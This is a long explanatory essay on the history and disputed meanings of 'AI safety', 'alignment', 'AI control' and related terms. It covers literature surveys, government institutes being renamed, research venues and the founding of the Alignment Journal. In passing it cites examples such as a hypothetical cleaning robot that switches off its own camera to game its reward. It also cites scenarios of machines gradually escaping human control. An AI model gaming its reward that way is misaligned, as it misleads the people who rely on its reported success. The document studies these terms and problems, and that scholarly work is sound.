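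In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used "the control problem" to mean the problem of keeping a machine much cleverer than people from acting against their interests. People might limit what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, or shape what it wants. The name was broader than "friendly AI" because it covered limits on what a machine could do as well as its motives, but it still referred to machines that did not exist. According to the glossary entry *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, some people use "AI control" for every way of preventing dangerous behaviour and keep "alignment" for giving an AI the right values.

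"Alignment" also became a name for the subject in 2014. That November the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem", and in the same few weeks MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda. It is unclear who thought of the word first. Russell has since said he did not coin the name, and a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment". The word spread widely from 2018, when a newsletter and a website for researchers, the Alignment Forum, began using it.

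"Alignment" is easier to apply to ordinary software than the older names, because it needs only a system and somebody whose wishes the system should follow. In *Some AI research areas* (2020), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley, described the usual meaning as getting an AI to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. This leaves out what happens when that person is a fraudster, and also what happens when many people have AI systems that do what they want, which worried Critch more. For example, a thousand trading programs could each follow their owner's wishes and still crash a market together.

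"AI ethics" and "responsible AI" developed alongside these names, mostly among different people. AI ethics researchers study matters such as fairness, accountability and transparency, for instance whether a program that screens job applicants treats men and women alike. "Responsible AI" covers much the same concerns and is common in companies that sell AI. For a while, people worried about extinction called their own subject "long-term safety" and grouped AI ethics with preventing car crashes as "short-term safety", although ethics researchers and engineers working on cars had little to do with each other.

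### Did researchers choose "AI safety" to look respectable?

"AI safety" became the usual name in the mid-2010s. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks people worried about extinction adopted the name around 2015 to make their concern legitimate, by widening it to include problems like self-driving car crashes (*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, 2026). In Hambrick and Chen's terms, they gave up some differentiation to gain legitimacy. Krueger thinks this partly worked, but it also brought in people who did not share the original concern. The institute's other research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger says people popularised "existential safety" to fight "exactly this dilution".

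Krueger's example of the wider meaning is a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
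- It might switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess, if its reward depends on seeing none (reward hacking).
- It might throw away something valuable because nobody has time to check every decision (scalable oversight).
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens (unsafe exploration).
- It might use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

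"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that nobody needed to "invoke these extreme scenarios" of superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. The paper therefore fits Krueger's account of what the name came to include, but it is weaker evidence of why, because its stated reason was precision, not respectability. It did not introduce the name, since it noted that people already called this work "AI safety" in public discussions. It extended the subject beyond superintelligence but not to privacy, security, fairness or economics, which it supported as separate areas of work.

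Better evidence comes from Critch, who gave his account six years before Krueger. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said that talk of safety became normal around 2015 and 2016, thanks partly to Amodei and colleagues and to a research agenda by Russell and others. People who cared about extinction then used "AI safety" as a "euphemism" for preventing it. Critch wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because computer scientists had been so unwilling to discuss any bad outcome of their work. He suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending to find extinction risk ridiculous, and said the paper still reads perfectly well.

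Critch is not an independent source, since he and Krueger had just written a long report together. But Dan Hendrycks, from another group, wrote in a later post with others that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper he co-authored, was intended for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". This shows that some researchers did choose their words to win over a sceptical audience, though the paper came out five years after *Concrete Problems*.

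Krueger himself once offered a less strategic explanation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which he wrote with Critch in 2020, listed reasons why so few technical papers discussed extinction. One was that its association with science fiction put academics off. Another was that most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, so researchers explain it through those "for the sake of concreteness". A researcher who only wanted a problem that could be tested that year would also have written about cleaning robots. Writings from the period support Krueger on the effect of the name and make the motive he describes plausible for some people, but none of them shows anyone in 2015 choosing "AI safety" for that reason. His account, like McCarthy's explanation of "artificial intelligence", is weakened by its reliance on what a participant remembered years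 later.

### Existential safety

*ARCHES* was an attempt to give the original concern its own name. Critch and Krueger argued that safety methods that work on current systems might fail on more powerful ones and create a false sense of security. Critch later defined AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to or worse than extinction. He counted it as an extreme special case of AI safety, a term he thought should keep its everyday meaning and cover the safety of self-driving cars.

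Critch also thought "safety" suggested the wrong kind of harm, because people normally use the word for sudden, local events such as a crash, while humanity could lose its position over many years without any single accident. *ARCHES* describes an economy in which companies run entirely by machines gradually outcompete those run by people, until humans have nothing left to trade. No one would have decided on this outcome, and fixing each machine separately would not prevent it. Preventing it would require rules that let many parties live together, and people usually call such rules ethics or governance.

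The narrower name therefore made some ethics research more central to the subject. In his 2020 post, Critch gave research areas what he called "entirely subjective" scores for how much they help existential safety. Accountability in machine learning got 8 out of 10 and fairness got 6. Preference learning, in which an AI works out what a person wants, got 1, as did robustness to changing conditions, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. The scores show that a researcher can care mainly about extinction without ignoring ethics.

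Burden and colleagues used almost the same definition as Critch in their history of the subject. But the new name did not replace the old one. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the most popular term for technical work on extinction risk. By 2026 he thought "AI safety" was again common shorthand for that work, though people also used it for much else.

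### Engineers who already used the word

Safety engineers had been working on aircraft, power stations and other dangerous machines for decades. They identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and change the machine or its surroundings to reduce the risk. An engineer might notice that a hospital delivery robot could block a fire exit, estimate how often this would happen, and add a sensor that keeps the robot away from the door.

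Francis Rhys Ward, who worked in a safety engineering programme at York before starting a doctorate on AI, described the two groups in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Safety engineers set requirements for a system, then use testing, expert judgement and regulation to gather evidence that it meets them. The newer group started from difficult theoretical questions about the goals of machines cleverer than people. Ward thought each group could learn from the other.

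Software safety engineering doesn't transfer completely to neural networks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that it relies on people having written the program's control structure, whereas a neural network learns its own and stores it in numbers that nobody can easily read. An engineer can inspect the line of code that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open, but a chatbot has no equivalent line to stop it from explaining how to make a bomb.

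AI researchers' definitions of safety problems don't always fit real accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with real cases to see what was difficult in practice and which of those difficulties the standard definitions didn't cover.

### What should count as AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compared three definitions of "AI safety" and asked which would be best to have, whatever people currently mean by the term. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, a project belongs if it applies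 the methods of safety engineering to AI. The table below applies these definitions to some typical projects.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing racial bias in face recognition | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses engineering methods |
| Working out whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making image recognition withstand deliberate tampering | Yes | Only if it bears on future catastrophes | Yes |
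| Designing licences for the largest models | Yes | Yes, if it aims to prevent catastrophes | No |
| Asking who may legitimately use AI to exercise power over others | No | No | No |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judged each meaning of "AI safety" by whether it explains why typical AI safety projects belong together and whether it would help reduce harm. On the first test, they pointed out that most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and could apply to small or large harms. A language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions because the internet text it was trained on contained both, so it would be odd to put the two problems in different fields.

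In their argument about harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, each organised around one meaning of "AI safety". A community that follows the Safety Conception chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two choose in the same way but first exclude some projects, so they will probably prevent less. One worry is that catastrophes would get less attention under the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it was likely to prevent the most harm, though they suspect it is not.

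This reply assumes that people in the wider community would judge merit well. In Whitley's account, a field's members decide whose work is good, so widening the field also changes who decides. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility may want a narrow field because outside reviewers would dismiss the idea before weighing the evidence, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may want a wide one for the opposite reason. The disagreement about the definition is therefore partly about how big the risk is, which no definition can settle.

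The Safety Conception also depends on researchers' aims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini complained that under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could do the same experiment and only one would count as AI safety research, because it mentioned future systems. But the same thing would happen under their own definition if one team wanted to prevent harm and the other was just curious.

They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear in the same venues, that companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that AI safety funders support work that doesn't mention catastrophe. This would be a large institutional change, since ethics and safety researchers rarely write papers together.

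### Counting the papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of the literature. On 1 November 2023, they searched the publication indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, about 14% of the total. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by the need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use.

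Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as training a program to recognise images when some of the training pictures are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", which included the few papers directly about extinction. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. They warned that defining the field by existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. They did not want work on existential risk to stop.

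The review shows that many researchers publish peer-reviewed work on the safety of present-day systems. It can't show what share of AI safety research this work makes up, because the method favours it. For example, a search for "robust" returns many statistics papers. The indexes also leave out most preprints (papers put online before peer review), company reports and online forums, where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged these omissions. Their search also came too early to include most research on the chatbots that made AI safety a public subject. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, shows that English-language news coverage of the term rose sharply only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

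### The case against a wide definition

Yudkowsky argues that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. "Broadening definitions is usually foolish," he told Albergotti for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). He also suspected that some researchers on AI bias were widening the term on purpose to weaken work against extinction, but the article contains no evidence for this. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, suggested that people name the particular problem they mean, such as deepfakes.

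Albergotti agreed with them. He asked readers to imagine that the American agency that protects workers from physical injury also handled discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He argued that no single body could do all this well, and that political fights about one task would damage the others. He was writing soon after Google's Gemini generated images of the founders of the United States as Black, and people at a government advisory meeting feared that conservatives would see AI safety as "woke AI".

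Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI rights at the White House, replied that the broad meaning was the original one. She said academics and companies' trust and safety teams had studied harmful algorithms first, and the British government had narrowed the term in 2023 when it set up an institute for future advanced AI. Nelson and Albergotti are probably describing different groups. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade a small circle used "AI safety" for catastrophic risks, while people working on bias and surveillance saw themselves as part of other fields. Nelson was right that those people had long worked on harm from algorithms, even if many of them didn't call it AI safety.

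Critch wanted separate names, but he told the Future of Life Institute that getting angry with people for caring about smaller risks slows everyone down. In his view, computer scientists' habit of describing only the benefits of their work hinders researchers on both bias and extinction.

### Governments drop the word

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the United States launched one in early 2024, but both governments have since dropped "safety" from the institutes' names.

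On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and was to work more closely with the defence and intelligence agencies.

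Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. Both descriptions are partly right. Nelson had already complained in 2024 that the institute was too narrow, so ruling out bias probably ended little existing research, but it did establish that the institute would not take on such work. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He added that the government could not ignore risks that might come from AI models themselves, without any malicious user, so the field's oldest concern survived the change of name.

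The name "security" also has drawbacks. Amodei and colleagues had listed security as a concern outside their subject, and the word draws attention to enemies more than to accidents. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, which carry serious risks of their own.

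The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that these would no longer limit innovators. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would still test models for dangers to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI, and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. The earlier institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills.

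Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The list of tasks mostly supports Carvao's view, except on testing, where it supports MacKenzie's.

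The centre has since changed its name again. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) still called it CAISI on 21 July 2026. By 12 October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Bostrom used "superintelligence" to name the danger, and the word is now in the name of an agency that promotes innovation. In November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). These troubles came more than a year after "safety" was dropped from the name, so dropping it is unlikely to have caused them.

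The two institutes also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by UK AISI, which coordinates the network, explained that members had refocused on the science of testing AI. The new name describes a method without specifying which harms the tests are for, so governments with different politics may find it easier to share.

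Krueger thinks that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry used the confusion between safety and "wokeness" to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and that some people adopted "AI security" as a result. Albergotti had feared something similar in 2024. But the British institute also dropped "safety" from its name, although its remit was already fairly narrow and a different party was in power, so a broad definition of safety can't be the whole explanation.

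### What the mixed names cost

Misunderstanding is the best-documented problem with the competing names. Critch had heard several people say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which is confusing if the words are taken literally. Krueger recently met a researcher who did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarked that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. He also describes ethics researchers mistaking safety researchers for people who want to speed up AI, and people who want to speed it up mistaking safety researchers for ethicists. These anecdotes come from two people who have campaigned for clearer terms, and they don't establish how common the misunderstandings are or whether they changed anybody's work.

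There is less evidence about searches. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms did not include "ethics", "fairness", "responsible" or "control", so the search would have missed a paper that used only those words, even if it was about preventing harm. Their 117 extra papers show that the search missed relevant work, but at least some were missing because the indexes don't cover preprints, which a different name would not fix. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also discarded about 86% of what they found. Words such as "robust" and "align" have many uses outside AI safety, but some of the discarded papers were on the right subject and were excluded for other reasons, such as being too specialised.

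Nobody appears to have tested search terms for AI safety as McKibbon's team did for implementation science. Such a study could count the fairness papers that a search for "AI safety" misses and the safety engineering papers that a search for "alignment" misses. It would not show whether anyone repeated an experiment or overlooked a danger because they missed those papers. Krueger, a frequent critic of the names, doesn't think the confusion over "AI safety" has done great damage to the discussion, but he expects "alignment" to cause more trouble.

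## AI safety: conferences, forums and a new journal

AI safety has no journal or conference that everyone in the field follows. Researchers can send a new result to a machine-learning conference, present it at a workshop, post it on a forum, put it online as a preprint or, if they work at an AI company, publish it on the company's website. Many do several of these with the same work. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) attributes this to researchers' wish to exchange ideas faster than they could through articles alone.

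### Where the work appears

Much of the peer-reviewed work on AI safety appears at conferences, because computer scientists treat a paper at a leading conference much as biologists treat an article in a leading journal. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that they judged to be mainly about AI safety or AI ethics.

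| Conference | All papers | On AI safety or ethics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| Learning Representations (ICLR) | 10,599 | 602 | 5.7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 779 | 5.5% |
| Machine Learning (ICML) | 7,979 | 406 | 5.1% |
| Five venues for language processing | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) | 890 | 814 | 91% |
| AI, Ethics and Society (AIES) | 583 | 535 | 92% |
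| Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) | 130 | 112 | 86% |

FAccT, AIES and SaTML published 23% of the papers on safety or ethics. The rest appeared at the big general conferences, where only about one paper in twenty was on these subjects and a paper's reviewers might well work on other subjects.

Some general conferences now invite papers on AI safety. AAAI issued a separate call for papers on AI alignment for its 2026 conference, with full papers due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November. Workshops at these conferences accept shorter, less finished papers, but those papers seldom count as formal publications when a researcher applies for a job.

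People who worry about extinction have relied more on the Alignment Forum. It replaced a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum, and opened as a trial in July 2018 and officially that October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their money into a conference or journal, but they thought an online forum would allow much faster and more thorough peer review.

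Companies also publish a good deal themselves. In March 2020 Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and his colleagues began a series called "Circuits", which explained what small groups of artificial neurons compute. It appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. *Distill*'s volunteer editors burned out and stopped publishing it in 2021, and Olah's next series came out on a website run by Anthropic, the AI company he had co-founded. The work is still free to read, but Anthropic now decides what appears on the site.

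Two newer conferences differ in scope. ILIAD is for people who work on mathematical theories of alignment, whereas the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which first met in Paris in February 2025, has both safety and ethics in its name. In a paper addressed to IASEAI's members, Roytburg and Miller remarked that even its calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The Association for Computing Machinery started the *Journal on Responsible Computing* in 2024, but it covers the ethical and social side of all computing.

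Meanwhile the literature has grown quickly. A search of one large preprint server for phrases that safety researchers use returns 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, counting each paper once. Some of the increase must come from authors who adopted the phrases for work they were already doing, as chemists did with "nano".

Funding for AI safety has become less concentrated. Until about 2023 the field depended on a few philanthropists, above all Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Governments then began funding it on a similar scale. Publicly announced grants up to mid-2026 total about $764 million, including about $177 million from Open Philanthropy and $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute. These figures are only roughly comparable because some of the government money has been budgeted but may not have been spent yet.

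The grants also leave out what companies spend on their own staff. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, posted 69 preprints in 2021 and 657 in 2025, but grants specifically for interpretability total only about $1 million. Company salaries and grants under broader headings probably funded most of the remaining work. At least 24 new safety organisations started in 2024 and 7 in 2025, though the records for 2024 are fuller, so the drop may not be real. Many have five people or fewer, and each new one is another place where results can appear.

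### A conference for fairness and accountability

Researchers on fairness and accountability first held a workshop alongside NeurIPS in 2014, then a full conference in New York in February 2018 under the abbreviation FAT* (fairness, accountability and transparency). That first conference published fewer than twenty papers. In one, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for telling men from women made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The ACM took on the conference in 2019, and the organisers changed the abbreviation to FAccT in 2020 but kept the same subject. From 2020 to 2025 the conference published 890 papers, or nearly 150 a year.

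A lawyer or sociologist who studies algorithms can publish at FAccT and expect reviewers to consider the subject worth studying. Alignment researchers had no conference of comparable size, and those who wanted peer-reviewed publications had to satisfy general machine-learning reviewers or write for another discipline.

Roytburg and Miller think separate conferences, funding and departments help keep safety and ethics researchers apart. FAccT may have made it easier for the two groups to avoid each other, but it can't have caused the split, because they already had different questions and funders before it existed.

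### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary. They used 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "informed consent", mostly from surveys of each area. A program first kept every paper that used at least one term. In a test on 75 unrelated papers, this step wrongly kept 41% based on the safety terms and 56% based on the ethics terms. To remove such papers, a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and discarded those that were mainly about something else. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

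Each remaining paper's score was its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms. Papers with no ethics terms counted as pure safety, those with no safety terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Even if every paper at FAccT and AIES had been pure ethics, those two conferences would have supplied fewer than half of the pure ethics papers, so although fairness research has its own conferences, most of it appears elsewhere.

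Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, using all of their papers. They then left out the 78% of authors with only one paper and drew a network of the other 4,564, linking any two who had written together. They found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that this share of the links joined people from the same side.

To interpret the figure, we need to know what it would be if people chose co-authors without regard to subject. Suppose a share p of the authors work on safety and the rest on ethics. A random link joins two safety researchers with probability p² and two ethics researchers with probability (1 − p)², so the expected share of links within a group is

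p² + (1 − p)²

The network had 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, so safety authors made up about 55% of the two groups combined. If links formed at random, about 51% (0.55² + 0.45²) would connect authors in the same group. Even if safety authors made up 60%, the expected share would be only 52%. The observed 83% is therefore well above random mixing.

But part of the difference follows from the method. Authors' labels come from their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever their interests, and always do if they have written exactly the same papers. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written together, because their joint paper would contain a term from one list or the other, giving at least one of them a mixed record. The roughly one link in six that crosses the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records. These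 authors make up 51% of the network, and the calculation must have assigned them to one side or the other.

Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% is the share of co-authorship links between people who both lean towards safety or both lean towards ethics, though they describe these people as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". A fairer test would label authors by their earlier papers and then look at whom they wrote with next. Oey and colleagues did something similar for cognitive science.

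Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect safety and ethics researchers. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% appeared on 88.1%. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. In most co-authorship networks a few prolific people connect everyone else, so the result is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

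Their figures on distance are more informative, though the gap is modest. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five co-author links of each other, against 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, slightly below the share for mixed pairs, which suggests that the ethics side is itself loosely connected.

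The sample contains no preprints, forum posts or company reports, and few if any of the people who publish only in those places. It also omits the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, and journals, where philosophers and lawyers publish much of their work. If forum writers rarely work with ethics researchers, the true gap is wider than it appears in the sample. Co-authorship also can't show whether people read each other's work.

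Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two complaints. Ethics researchers argue that worrying about unlikely catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers argue that much ethics work is hard for an engineer to use, since a call for "justice" doesn't specify what to change in a model. Neither complaint would disappear if everyone attended the same conference, but Roytburg and Miller recommend conference tracks where technical and social scientists must write papers together and mixed panels judge them. They also want shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups fairly.

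### Why the Alignment Journal is a journal

In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, and the physicist Jess Riedel announced the newest venue, a journal for theorists, in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They wanted to publish work that deserves "a more rigorous assessment than a blog post" but would be hard to publish at a machine-learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a score on a standard test.

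In a later post, the organisers of the Alignment Journal criticised the existing venues. They wrote that traditional journals are slow and that their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are faster, but the organisers thought they put too much weight on short-term performance gains and relied on rushed reviewers. They also wrote that workshops are expensive to attend and filter papers poorly, and that forum posts reach readers at once but experts read only the most popular ones carefully. This last complaint is at odds with what the Alignment Forum's founders hoped for in 2018. Neither group measured the quality of reviews, but the journal's organisers were relying on experience of the forum that its founders couldn't yet have had.

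They gave several reasons for starting a journal when most of machine learning prefers conferences:

- A conference usually accepts papers once a year. That does little harm in a subject with many conferences, because an author who misses one deadline can try the next, but alignment had no good home at the others.
- Running an event takes a lot of work that doesn't improve the reviewing.
- Conferences find many of their reviewers among the people who submit papers, and the organisers wanted to bring in reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

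The organisers conceded that deadlines make people work faster, but thought they also lead to careless reviews. They decided to offer reviewers money for speed instead.

### Paying reviewers and publishing their views

Academic reviewers normally work for nothing. The Alignment Journal proposed a payment for each review, and its organisers gave this as a starting point:

payment = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + summary bonus

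Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for any other, appendices don't count as pages, and "weeks early" means weeks before a four-week deadline. The reviewer who also writes a public summary gets a $300 bonus. For a 20-page paper, the part in brackets is $500, so an ordinary review that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent review that arrives two weeks early earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500 if the reviewer also writes the summary.

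The formula pays much more for quality on long papers than on short ones. An excellent review of the 20-page paper earns an extra $500, more than a reviewer could gain by hurrying. For a five-page paper, it earns only an extra $200, the same as finishing two weeks early, so a reviewer of short papers has more reason to rush.

The organisers thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper, and pointed out that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They had already tried a simpler scheme, costing about $850 per paper, for the proceedings of ILIAD's 2025 conference. Reviewers there sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the early promptness was due to the money rather than the conference's deadlines.

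If reviewers are paid, an editor could favour friends, and reviewers could quarrel with editors over whether their reviews were excellent. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept the money, so the organisers plan to let reviewers direct it to a charity. The organisers also worried that other academics would see the payments as another way for researchers to take donors' money for themselves.

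The Alignment Journal's more unusual idea is to publish a summary of a paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organisers first called this a "reviewer abstract". A normal journal tells readers only that it accepted a paper, not what else the reviewers learned. If the authors and reviewers can't agree on the summary's wording, the authors may withdraw the paper.

One summary from the ILIAD proceedings shows how this can help. It covers a paper that offers a mathematical model of how general abilities appear as AI systems get bigger. According to the paper's abstract, general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, agreed that this was the most important result, but explained that nothing in the model actually learns and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic, both of which readers need to know when deciding whether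 to believe the result.

The organisers allow authors and reviewers to use AI freely. They also consider giving reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, which costs $30 to $50 per paper, but probably only after the reviewers have submitted their own reports, so that a single AI opinion doesn't sway them all.

### Who decides, and what they decline

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal named its editors and published its scope. Its eight senior editors have the final say on every scholarly question. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who studies how to make AI systems follow the goals of users and society, and Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI will be safe. Others made their names in older subjects, including the philosopher Seth Lazar, the theoretical neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team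 at Google DeepMind. A senior editor usually recruits an "action editor" to run each paper's review, and the whole board hears appeals.

Seven advisers help the new journal with strategy and don't normally handle papers. One of them is the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. In Hambrick and Chen's terms, people with such reputations give the journal some legitimacy before it has published anything.

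Philanthropists pay for the journal. One commenter on the first announcement asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making tests of their models' abilities more prestigious. One of the organisers replied that accepting such money would probably create more risk of bias than it was worth, although they might consider personal donations from company employees.

The editors want claims that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". These include theorems, proofs that some approach can't work, and conceptual arguments precise enough to be wrong. They also welcome experiments that test such claims, rigorous studies of misbehaviour in the most advanced AI systems, and negative results. An accepted paper must be correct and improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing that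 at least some alignment researchers could read at the moment.

They reject several common kinds of AI safety paper without review:

- new benchmarks and data sets
- tests of what a model can or tends to do, unless they come with an advance in theory
- reports of what somebody found inside a neural network, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- attacks on models, or defences against them, that ignore theory
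- surveys without much synthesis, and essays that mainly state a position or an agenda.

For now the editors are also unlikely to review work on governance, ethics, the effects of AI on society or the security of AI systems. The journal's scope therefore excludes a large part of what other people call AI safety, including much of the testing that government institutes do.

The organisers had a practical reason for starting narrowly. When a commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon* asked whether they would take very abstract philosophy, they answered that a journal can review a subject well only if it has a good editor for it. They also feared that a technical journal in a new and disputed field would suffer from "even a slight perception of softness", but they saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters most. This is the conflict between differentiation and legitimacy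 that Hambrick and Chen describe.

### Does "alignment" describe it?

Another commenter asked why the organisers had chosen the word "alignment". The commenter took it to mean the fairly specific task of giving an AI human values, and thought the journal's subject looked more like "theoretical AI safety". The commenter researches which AI systems would be harmless for other reasons, such as not pursuing goals without restraint.

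I would expect the name to mislead in both directions.

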